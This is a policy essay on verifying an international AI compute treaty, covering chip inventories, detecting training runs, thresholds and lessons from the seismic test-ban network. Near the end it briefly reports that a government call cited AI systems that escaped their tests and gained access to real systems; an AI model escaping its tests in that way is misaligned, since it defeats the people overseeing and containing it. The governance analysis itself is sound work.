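The Entity List is shared more widely because it is public. It lists the names and aliases of companies for exporters and foreign governments to watch, but not how many chips those companies hold. C4ADS recommends closer coordination between BIS and its trading partners, particularly in Southeast Asia. China, where the buyers are, has no obvious reason to take part, since the exports violate American law and supply Chinese institutions with chips they want.

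## What treaty verification needs and what these sources leave out

Suppose a group of states, including the United States and China, agreed on two rules. No one under their authority may conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each state must declare every cluster that can perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision. Both numbers come from the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The agreement limits compute because models are harder to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, and names compute as one of the most promising things to verify instead.

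*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on how well its members can tell whether the others are complying, so states may not sign one that lacks verification.

### Five data needs

To check the two rules, a government would need:

- a complete list of chips, since any that are missing could form an undeclared cluster
- their location, so that inspectors can count them and notice if they move
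- a record of what the chips are doing, because a declared cluster is legal and a very long training run on it is not
- detection in time, because a finished run leaves a file of weights that its owner can copy and hide
- evidence that the accused state would accept, or could not easily dismiss in front of the other members

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that declared chips are used as their owners say and checking that there are no undeclared chips. A state that passed only one of these checks could still be breaking the agreement.

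Some proposals would need much more detailed data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

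Evidence of how chips are used is the hardest to get because it requires access to the inside of a data centre. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when they failed to agree on a complete test ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification (War on the Rocks). An AI treaty that also avoided intrusive checks would cover the location of chips but not their use.

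### What each source provides

| Source | List of chips | Location | Use | Speed | Standing with an accused state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | No | No | Only harm that reaches the press | Days after the news | Press reports, easy to deny |
| US export licences | Licensed exports only | Stated destination | Stated purpose | Before shipment | One government's confidential files |
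| EU model notifications | No | No | Training compute of models offered in the EU | Two weeks from reaching or foreseeing the threshold | The developer's own figures |
| EU energy reports | No | Yes, in confidence | No | Yearly | The operator's own figures |
| Joint tests by institutes | No | No | Abilities of finished models | After training | Agreed methods, but China is not a member |
| Developers' disclosures | No | No | Shares of compute, pretraining loss | Irregular | Partly audited, with redactions |
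| Estimates of training compute | No | No | Size of some known runs | After release | Weak without the developer's data |
| Satellite images and permits | Rough number per site | Yes, for large sites | No | Months | Anyone can buy the images, but the chip type is often a guess |
| Chip sales and customs data | Rough totals | Country at best | No | One to several months | Official records with several possible explanations |
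| Smuggling investigations | Single shipments | Sometimes exact | Rarely | Months or years | Strong in court, but gathered by one side |

Developers supply most of the information on how chips are used, but they are the parties whose compliance a treaty would have to verify. Information on where chips are located comes mostly from outsiders, who cannot see what the chips are doing. No source provides a complete list of chips.

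*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It lists satellite images and open-source information separately as less robust supplements. Most of the sources in the table are supplements of this kind.

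The great advantage of these sources is that a government can use many of them without anyone's permission. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys both verification methods that one country can use alone and those that need both countries. Any government can get satellite images and sales figures today, but it would need an agreement to put a power meter in another country's data centre.

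### How many clusters are missing

Epoch AI's data-centre database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the AI compute in operation, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The database therefore misses an estimated 21 to 70 per cent. Converting these shares into numbers of clusters requires a figure for total AI compute worldwide.

Epoch AI gives the 99 sites in its database a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computers. The five largest have 4.4 gigawatts and 4.85 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 per megawatt. If the others are similar, the database contains

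15,700 × 1,100 ≈ 17 million H100-equivalents,

and the world total is 17 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 37 million.

Other figures suggest this is about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that companies had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates growth of 3.3 times a year, which would bring sales to about 50 million a year later, though the newest chips would still be waiting for installation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July the database covered about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million, but the 12 million may include sites under construction, which would make the total too high.

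With 37 million in operation, the missing compute is equivalent to the following numbers of clusters at the threshold for declaration.

| Share located | Compute not located (H100-equivalents) | Clusters of 50,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 7.8 million | 150 |
| 46% | 20 million | 400 |
| 30% | 26 million | 510 |

The true range is probably wider, because the table holds the world total fixed, and a low share could also mean that the world has more chips than Epoch AI estimates. Holding the 17 million located chips fixed instead gives a world total of 22 million chips at a 79 per cent share and 57 million at 30 per cent, with between 90 and nearly 800 clusters missing. At 16-bit precision, a cluster needs twice as many chips to reach the threshold, so all the cluster counts would halve.

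These are upper limits on the number of undeclared clusters. The compute is missing from one research group's database, but its owners, their power companies and often their governments know where it is. Much of it must also be in sites too small to count. However, the computers in a cluster at the treaty's threshold need only about 73 megawatts if the chips are H100s, and about 40 with the more efficient chips at Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, so a cluster could be above the threshold and still be in the size range where the database is least complete.

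Coverage is also uneven between countries, and a treaty would need good coverage of each major party. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the compute delivered since 2022 at about 10 per cent. If the same share applies to the 37 million H100-equivalents in operation, China has 3.7 million. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 81,000, and Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Three sites of that size would contain about 240,000, or 7 per cent of the Chinese total. The remaining 3.5 million would be enough for nearly 70 clusters. The worldwide figure of 46 per cent therefore gives an American negotiator little assurance about China.

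### Runs that end between reports

A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 per cent of its peak, needs about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the run starts on a random day in a 91-day quarter, there is a 32 per cent chance (29 ÷ 91) that it is still going when the next quarterly report is due. In the other 68 per cent of cases, it starts and finishes between two reports. A run that starts just after one report ends about 62 days before the next.

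Larger clusters leave even less time.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Chance that a quarterly report falls during the run | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,500 | 29 days | 32% | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 15 days | 16% | 3.5 hours |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 24 hours | 1% | 14 minutes |

Monthly reports would nearly always catch a run in progress on the smallest of these clusters, but would catch one on Colossus 2 only about 3 per cent of the time. The American solution, advance notice, works for companies that intend to obey, but a state planning a violation would leave the run out of its notice.

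Late detection is still useful because a state that expects to be caught, even two months afterwards, may decide not to cheat. But it cannot undo the training, just as the test-ban network cannot undo an explosion. To stop a run before it finishes, monitors would need continuous data from every declared cluster. Even daily inspections would be too slow for the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

### Accounting for chip-hours

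*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data centre could prove it had stayed within a limit. The operator keeps a register of every job on its chips, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator must then show that the chip-hours left unverified would be too few for a banned run.

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. A site with 100,000 H100s has

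100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million chip-hours a year.

Inspectors would therefore have to verify all but 4 per cent of the site's work, and all but 0.3 per cent at Colossus 2. If the limit were 10²⁴, they could leave only 0.04 per cent unverified at the smaller site.

Current proposals for audits are not accurate enough to rule out a hidden training run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve would be 53 million chip-hours a year, enough for one and a half runs of 10²⁶ operations. Their audit is meant to show whether a company has shifted its compute away from research, which is easier than detecting a single hidden run.

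Inspectors could verify an entry by repeating part of the job on chips in a second data centre and comparing the results. Both sides would have to trust that data centre not to leak the model or the data, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". It presents physical access as more promising, since this can often replace technology that is not ready.

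AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this idea furthest. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of compute use. They could concentrate on the jobs that use the most compute. With this access, inspectors would find it very hard to miss a large run on a declared cluster.

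The obvious objection is that inspectors would learn the companies' secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that states can already steal most of them through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs. This is only partly convincing, because a government that believes its companies are leaking secrets is more likely to tighten security than to admit a rival's inspectors. Anthropic would not even let METR publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

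### Evidence from both sides

An accused state can reject even excellent evidence. An American indictment may trace servers to China by serial number, but American agents gathered the evidence and an American court will judge it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that national intelligence has a similar weakness, because third parties find it hard to check.

Raw data helps because each side can do its own analysis. With satellite images, for example, China could buy a picture of Colossus 2 as easily as an American researcher could buy one of Horinger. But an estimate of compute from such a picture depends on which chips are inside. The accused state could always claim that they were older ones, and only a visit would settle the matter. Scher and colleagues' draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would have to rely on the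 other's conclusions.

Researchers from the two countries have begun to work on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn policy goals into specific claims that the other side can check. It sorts verification methods into three groups, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The paper appeared only on 24 November, and the researchers say that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing.

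### Balancing chips made against chips found

Several weak sources can be stronger together if they fail for different reasons. The best example is a balance of chips:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips declared and confirmed.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the leading manufacturers hand over detailed production and sales records. Monitors would compare these records with the compute each country had declared, then check further against satellite images and electricity data. The same calculation works for a single country if monitors add its imports and subtract its exports.

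This method can detect a hidden cluster before anyone knows where to look. A smuggler's false label does not change how many chips TSMC made, and if a state builds underground to avoid satellites, the chips it bought will still be missing from the balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

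The balance can be no more accurate than its least accurate figure. An error of 10 per cent in a world total of 37 million H100-equivalents would be 3.7 million, or about 73 clusters. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, so the error also differs between companies. Full access to manufacturers' records would greatly reduce the error. But even if the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of all chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 555,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 11 clusters.

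Today's public figures would also be a poor basis for a balance of chips sold against chips installed. Epoch AI often uses sales figures to infer which chips are in a building, so its estimates of installed chips are not fully independent of the sales figures they would be checked against.

Some sources share the same weaknesses, and adding more sources of the same kind would not help. Customs statistics, export licences and American smuggling cases concern chips that cross a border, so they don't cover Huawei chips made and installed in China. The main evidence on those chips is analysts' production estimates, which for 2025 were about four times the Commerce Department's. Incident databases, searches for data centres and estimates of smuggling rely heavily on news reports, so they are weaker in countries that control their press.

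Chip accounting also would not show what the declared chips were being used for. If a treaty relied on it alone, operators of the world's largest clusters could break the limit undetected.

### Frontier models below the limit

Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations prompted a more basic objection to compute-based verification. As an example, backslashN cited Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would make new training methods public, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, smaller clusters become dangerous, and monitors may not know about them.

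Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site would need 146 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, the same site could train an equally capable model in much less time.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 146 days | 77 days | 40 days |
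| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 146 days | 24 days | 4 days |

backslashN is therefore right that a limit of 10²⁶ offers little protection, but most of the weakness existed before Anthropic's statement. A hidden site of this size could already have broken the limit in five months. The new information is that such a run may be enough for a frontier model, provided the developer has methods as good as Anthropic's. A secret project would normally have to discover those methods itself, which takes a great deal of compute for experiments. Plan A removes that obstacle by publishing them, so the objection is stronger against Plan A than against an agreement that keeps methods secret.

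Two replies on the same forum make the problem look less absolute. Vladimir Nesov argued that its severity depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He supposed that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods are now three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These numbers are guesses, and another threefold gain would bring Fable 5.0 down to about 3 × 10²⁵. A second commenter, 2001zhaozhao, thought the main implication was that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. This reading seems the most accurate. Compute-based verification can still delay dangerous development, but the disclosure suggests that the delay would be shorter than its supporters had thought.

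### Lower thresholds

The simplest response is to lower the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, deliberately far below the compute used to train today's frontier models, which MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute. The parties could change the thresholds later and make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

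A limit 100 times lower gives more time, but the amount depends on how fast methods improve. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ after

ln 100 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years at a sixfold annual gain, or

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.9 ≈ 7.2 years at a gain of 1.9 times.

For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Verifying that restriction would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers, because research can advance on small clusters and on paper. None of the existing sources monitors this research.

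Existing models are another difficulty. Under the draft, people could keep using models trained before the agreement, including very large ones, and could train them further within a separate limit. That limit has to be much lower than the limit on new models because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues, training a strong base model to reason improves it more per operation than further pretraining does. A cluster at the declaration threshold could use up a limit of 10²³ operations in 42 minutes.

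### Control of chips instead of runs

Another response is to restrict who may have chips, whatever they do with them. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities works this way. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need

10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 79 million seconds, or 2.5 years,

to reach the ban. Monitors would not have to know what was happening on such a small cluster, because its owner could do little with it alone. It could, however, pass the draft's lower threshold of 10²², above which a run needs approval, in nine days.

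The main way around this limit is to connect many small clusters. 500 groups of 16 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months, ignoring losses from slow connections. At the draft's price of about $500,000 per group, they would cost $250 million, which a state could afford. The state would have to obtain 8,000 chips without the manufacturers' records revealing this, then hide 500 sites and the people running them.

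MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests limiting each group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, in addition to limiting its speed. Without the memory limit, cheaters could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed, which are better suited to distributed training. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Each additional site would involve purchases, electricity bills and staff that could expose the project.

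The news about Anthropic weakens the case for controlling chips less than the case for limiting training runs, because training still requires chips even when it requires fewer operations. But controlling chips requires the complete list that no current source provides, and inspectors would still have to check whether the chips in monitored facilities were training new models or running existing ones.

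### Limits on capability and research

An agreement could also limit what models can do, which is closer to what governments worry about. A limit based on the capability score Kaplan favours would apply to a dangerous model even if it took only 10²⁵ operations to train.

A developer may break a capability limit before it tests the model, because nobody knows a model's score for certain until after at least part of its training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three further difficulties: making sure that the developer has submitted the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and making the test effective. The institutes' joint exercises illustrate the last difficulty, since three friendly governments obtained scores up to 9.4 points apart for the same model. Testing also can't catch a model that the developer conceals, so a capability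 limit would still require counting chips.

A cap on research compute would also restrict developers that advance through experiments instead of very large runs. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year is too short to prevent disaster and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Monitors could not check the cap from outside a data centre, because an experiment uses the same chips and power as a chatbot answering questions.

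## Which sources could grow into monitoring infrastructure

None of these sources could verify a treaty today. Seismic stations were in a similar position in 1976, when many countries owned them but had no agreed way to combine their recordings. Twenty years later, the test-ban treaty established a single global network. A group of scientists had prepared most of the network's seismic part, starting long before their governments agreed to stop testing.

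### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments first tried to design the whole system at once. At a conference in Geneva in July 1958, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land-based control posts, which nobody built. The two superpowers could not agree on how many ambiguous events would need an inspection each year. The Soviets estimated 20 and the Americans 100. Experts met from time to time until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of that group's members.

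In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a network of existing and planned stations, along with the communication links and data centres they would need. The United States attended the first session that August, and the Soviet Union had joined by the fourth, a year later. India, Pakistan and both German states also took part in the early sessions, and China had an expert there by 1986.

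The Group divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was mainly the full recording, or waveform, which stations would send only on request because it was far larger. Three large tests followed.

The first seismic data exchange experiment ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984 (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts*). Stations in 37 countries sent Level I data over the telecommunications system of the world's weather services. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed the data and sent lists of events back to the participants (*Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*). The main weakness in the design was that analysts at each station reduced every signal to a few numbers, so a centre that doubted a reading had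 little to check it against. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms.

The second test did so for 42 days in spring 1991, with 34 countries, 60 stations and a fourth centre in Canberra. The Group of Scientific Experts' *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991) is frank about the problems:

- About 20 per cent of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline.
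- The centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages.
- Analysts could not match more than half of the signals to any event.
- Final bulletins were generally a day or two late, and a few were more than two weeks late.
- About half of the stations were in or around Europe, with few in Africa and South America.
- All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins.

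The last problem is the most relevant to AI. The centres used agreed procedures and exchanged results every day, but still produced different lists.

The third test, which began in January 1995, had a single centre in Arlington, Virginia, that collected data in real time. By 1996, 60 countries had taken part, according to the Group of Scientific Experts' *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement*. Connecting them took practical help, and NORSAR's work over two years included fitting existing foreign stations with interfaces and links to Arlington (Mykkeltveit, 1996, *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3*). *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996) explains that an equally important aim of the test was to supply technical information to the treaty negotiators, who had begun talks in January 1994. The centre's software later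 moved to Vienna, where the treaty's own data centre took over.

### Why rival states took part

Joining the Group did not commit a state to anything. Chinese experts had attended it for years by the time the treaty negotiations began. China still wanted to continue nuclear testing at that point, and France wanted to keep the option open (ACRONYM Reports).

The Group also avoided accusations. After 15 years of work, it had not yet studied how to use its data to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and each government would decide for itself which had occurred. Each state shared recordings, mostly of natural earthquakes, and received everyone else's in return. The Soviet Union had a centre in Moscow to analyse them.

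The United States paid for some of the equipment out of self-interest. In 1968 it agreed to finance a large array of seismometers in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna note in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the agreement allowed open sharing of the data. In 2000 the array became the first certified facility in the International Monitoring System (IMS). Political change in Moscow also helped. Ringdal and colleagues describe a new atmosphere in the Group after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

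### Conditions for growth

Four conditions seem to have mattered most. The Group had a technical mandate, which let its members work on data formats while their governments disagreed about the treaty. The main rivals were both members, so neither had to accept a system that the other had designed. Countries kept control of their own stations. In the 1991 test, for example, Britain sent data from its station at Eskdalemuir in Scotland (Hansard (1992)). Everyone also reported in a common format, without which the Group could not have counted late, duplicate and faulty messages.

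A monitoring system also needs a basis that outlasts one government. The American survey of AI developers asked technical questions in a standard form, but it depended on Executive Order 14110 and lost its basis when the next president revoked the order. The Group's mandate came from an international conference, so a change of government in Washington or Moscow could not end it in the same way. National funding was less secure. In April 1976 the American agency that paid for the Norwegian array announced that its priorities had changed and it would fund only a smaller version.

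AI monitoring could not afford to grow as slowly. The Group needed eight years to get from its mandate to its first large test. Even at the lower estimate of progress in training methods, 1.9 times a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall over eight years by a factor of

1.9⁸ ≈ 170.

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 6 × 10²³, well below both the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵) and California's threshold (10²⁶).

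### The candidates

The table compares the existing sources by the four conditions.

| Source | Technical mandate | China and the US both inside | Data in national hands | Common format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD collections | Yes, for incidents and risk management | No, China is not a member | No, the OECD publishes them | Yes, but most fields are optional |
| Network of institutes | Yes | No, China is absent | Yes, where members run their own tests | Partly, through voluntary guidance |
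| EU reporting | No, it enforces a law | No | No, the Commission holds the main reports | Yes, within the EU |
| Developers' exchange | Yes, for threats | No, all the members are American | No, companies hold them | No shared units for loss or compute |
| Independent datasets | Yes | Neither government has a role | No | Yes, but set by one research group |
| Trade records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no international code isolates AI chips |

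**Trade records** come closest to meeting all four conditions, although nobody designed them for monitoring AI. The United States, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore could agree on matching national codes for AI chips and the servers that contain them, defined by processing performance. Analysts could then compare the countries' monthly figures without guessing which servers were for AI. China is the most likely obstacle, because it has little reason to make its own figures more precise as long as the United States uses trade data to enforce export controls. Better codes would also not cover chips that China makes and installs at home.

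**The network of institutes** is the closest in spirit to the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members could repeat their 2024 exercise on a larger scale, with every institute running the same test on the same open-weight model and publishing its score before seeing the others' scores. A Chinese institute could follow the published instructions without joining the network. That would avoid the membership problem, but American policy, which treats the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence, might still discourage members from comparing their results with China's.

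The network's methods are already spreading through bilateral agreements. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the two countries will explore exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. Norway is not one of the network's ten founding members. The statement creates no legal obligations. Even a much larger network would mainly produce comparable test results for finished models, so it could not replace a record of compute.

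**EU reporting** contains the best official figures on training compute, but other governments hardly see them. The European Commission could start by publishing how many models companies have notified, grouped by the size of the training run. It could then sign a confidentiality agreement with one partner, such as the UK or Japan, and share the underlying figures with that partner. Companies would probably object that so few developers train the largest models that readers could work out whose model was in the highest group. The Commission has already been cautious about releasing data on individual data centres.

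**Independent datasets** need to be checked by a second team. Most estimates of AI data centres and chips come from one organisation, Epoch AI, so nobody knows how much another competent team's estimates would differ. A Chinese university and an American one could each estimate the capacity of the same 20 sites from the same satellite images, then publish both sets of figures. The 1991 seismic test suggests the figures would differ more than expected. The hardest part would be getting permission, since a Chinese team might not be free to publish its conclusions about Chinese sites.

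**The OECD's collections** have a wide reach but gather too little information. The OECD could make the date, the country and the developer's name mandatory on its incident form, and add a question on training compute to the Hiroshima questionnaire. The questionnaire is voluntary, so companies that dislike the new question could stop answering.

**The developers' exchange** involves the most informative data but is the least likely to become international by itself. A government institute could keep a secret set of texts and measure the pretraining loss of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on it, which would put their curves on one scale. Each company would have to give the institute access to unreleased models. Chinese developers would have even less reason to give an American or British institute such access.

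### A network of existing bodies

People who want more sharing disagree about who should organise it. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) proposes connecting existing institutes instead of creating a central authority.

Komaitis takes the internet as his model. One organisation develops its technical standards, regional registries manage its addresses, and another body coordinates its names, but none of them runs the whole internet. Internet security developed in the same way. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, separate response teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and from 1990 they could exchange information through a forum called FIRST. For AI, Komaitis wants an evaluation in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi. He calls for common standards, secure channels for sensitive information,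 and accreditation to show which institutes can safely handle the most advanced systems.

This approach can start with existing institutes and could continue if one government withdrew. Local experts may also notice risks, for example in their own language, that an evaluator in California would miss.

The comparison with internet security works less well for a treaty. The members of FIRST all want to stop the same attacks, so they gain by reporting what they find. A state hiding a training run has the opposite incentive, and a network of willing institutes can't force it to answer. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. His proposal suits incidents and evaluations much better than finding undeclared chips.

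### A new institution

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led a call for stronger control of frontier AI. Its third point asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call also asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

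Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, lists 22 names, representing 20 countries (Finland twice) and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By mid-October, Komaitis wrote of more than 30. The call was open to further endorsements, so all three counts may have been right when they were made. When Stanciuc counted, the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

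The case for an institution is that somebody has to hold the data. A government might give confidential figures to a body with legal duties, professional staff and equal access for all members, but would never email them to 30 separate institutes. The seismic tests also moved from several centres to one. A permanent body could keep asking for data after ministers had turned to other issues.

But an institution cannot supply data that its members refuse to give. The IMS works because its stations existed and had exchanged data for years before the treaty gave them a headquarters. An AI body founded today would have no agreed unit for compute and no tested way to check a declaration. The call's supporters could begin with a six-week trial in which each country reports the chips, power use and workloads of one data centre. Norway has a good opportunity to do this in 2027, when it will chair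 Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation and make frontier AI safety its main focus (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

A second declaration followed in Paris on 9 November, this time with companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine states, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early-warning systems. But they set no deadlines or reporting format, and they left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

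The Dutch text includes verification among the areas where signatories want immediate results, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The Canadian version lists six states and ten companies. Canada's page describes the statement as still being updated, which may explain why the lists differ, but it is unclear whether every signatory accepted the mention of verification. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

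### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

Events since its publication in March give this some support. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and two months later the Finnish–Norwegian call cited AI systems that had escaped their tests and gained access to real systems. The incident injured nobody, and it led to declarations but did not get governments to exchange data. It may take a much worse incident to bring in the United States and China.

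Even if this is right, it is a reason to prepare. The test-ban negotiators finished in under three years because the Group had already spent 17 years on the seismic part of the system. Governments in a crisis will use whatever monitoring is ready, and if none is, they may agree on a limit that nobody can check. A crisis could also make them more secretive, especially if each suspected the other of causing it.

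### Keeping the data national

Governments also have good security reasons not to share. A complete register of large clusters would show an adversary which buildings to attack, which networks to infiltrate, and how much compute a state could mobilise in a war. One careless member could expose the whole shared database, and a leak could not be undone. The US Commerce Department was worried about storing such data even for its own use.

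These reasons apply strongly to site plans and security measures, but less to totals. Governments could adopt a compromise based on the Group's two levels. Each would routinely declare its total H100-equivalents and its number of clusters above a threshold, but keep the list of sites to itself. Others would compare the declaration with their own satellite images and trade data. If a state declared 60 large clusters and a rival believed it had found 70, the rival could ask about particular sites. The rival would have to reveal some of what it had learned from its satellites, but neither side would have to publish a full list.

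### China, the United States and the UN panel

The United States and China matter most for such an exchange, and they are not close to one. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. That September, an American official told the UN that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the summits of 2026 revealed a widening divide between them. Neither country is on the published lists of signatories to the Finnish–Norwegian call or the Paris declaration, and neither appears to have offered the other regular data on its chips or training runs.

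China might not open its data centres even though it supports a new organisation, and the United States could still accept a narrow technical exchange while opposing central control. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged seismic data during the Cold War without agreeing on who should govern nuclear weapons. But both had seismic stations whose recordings they could share without much risk. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a national total of chips, which the United States has never published.

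The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, might help with monitoring. Its 40 members review existing research and write an annual report. The panel could settle some of the technical questions on which shared data depends, such as which numerical precision to use when measuring a cluster's speed, or whether a model's training total should include synthetic data. It could also publish competing estimates of each country's compute side by side, with their margins of error.

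Under its present mandate, the panel could not take over the Group's other work. The Group's experts represented governments, which could instruct their own stations and data centres to take part in a test. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have no stations. Their mandate also excludes military uses of AI. To organise a trial exchange of compute data, the panel would need a wider mandate from the General Assembly and governments willing to supply the data.
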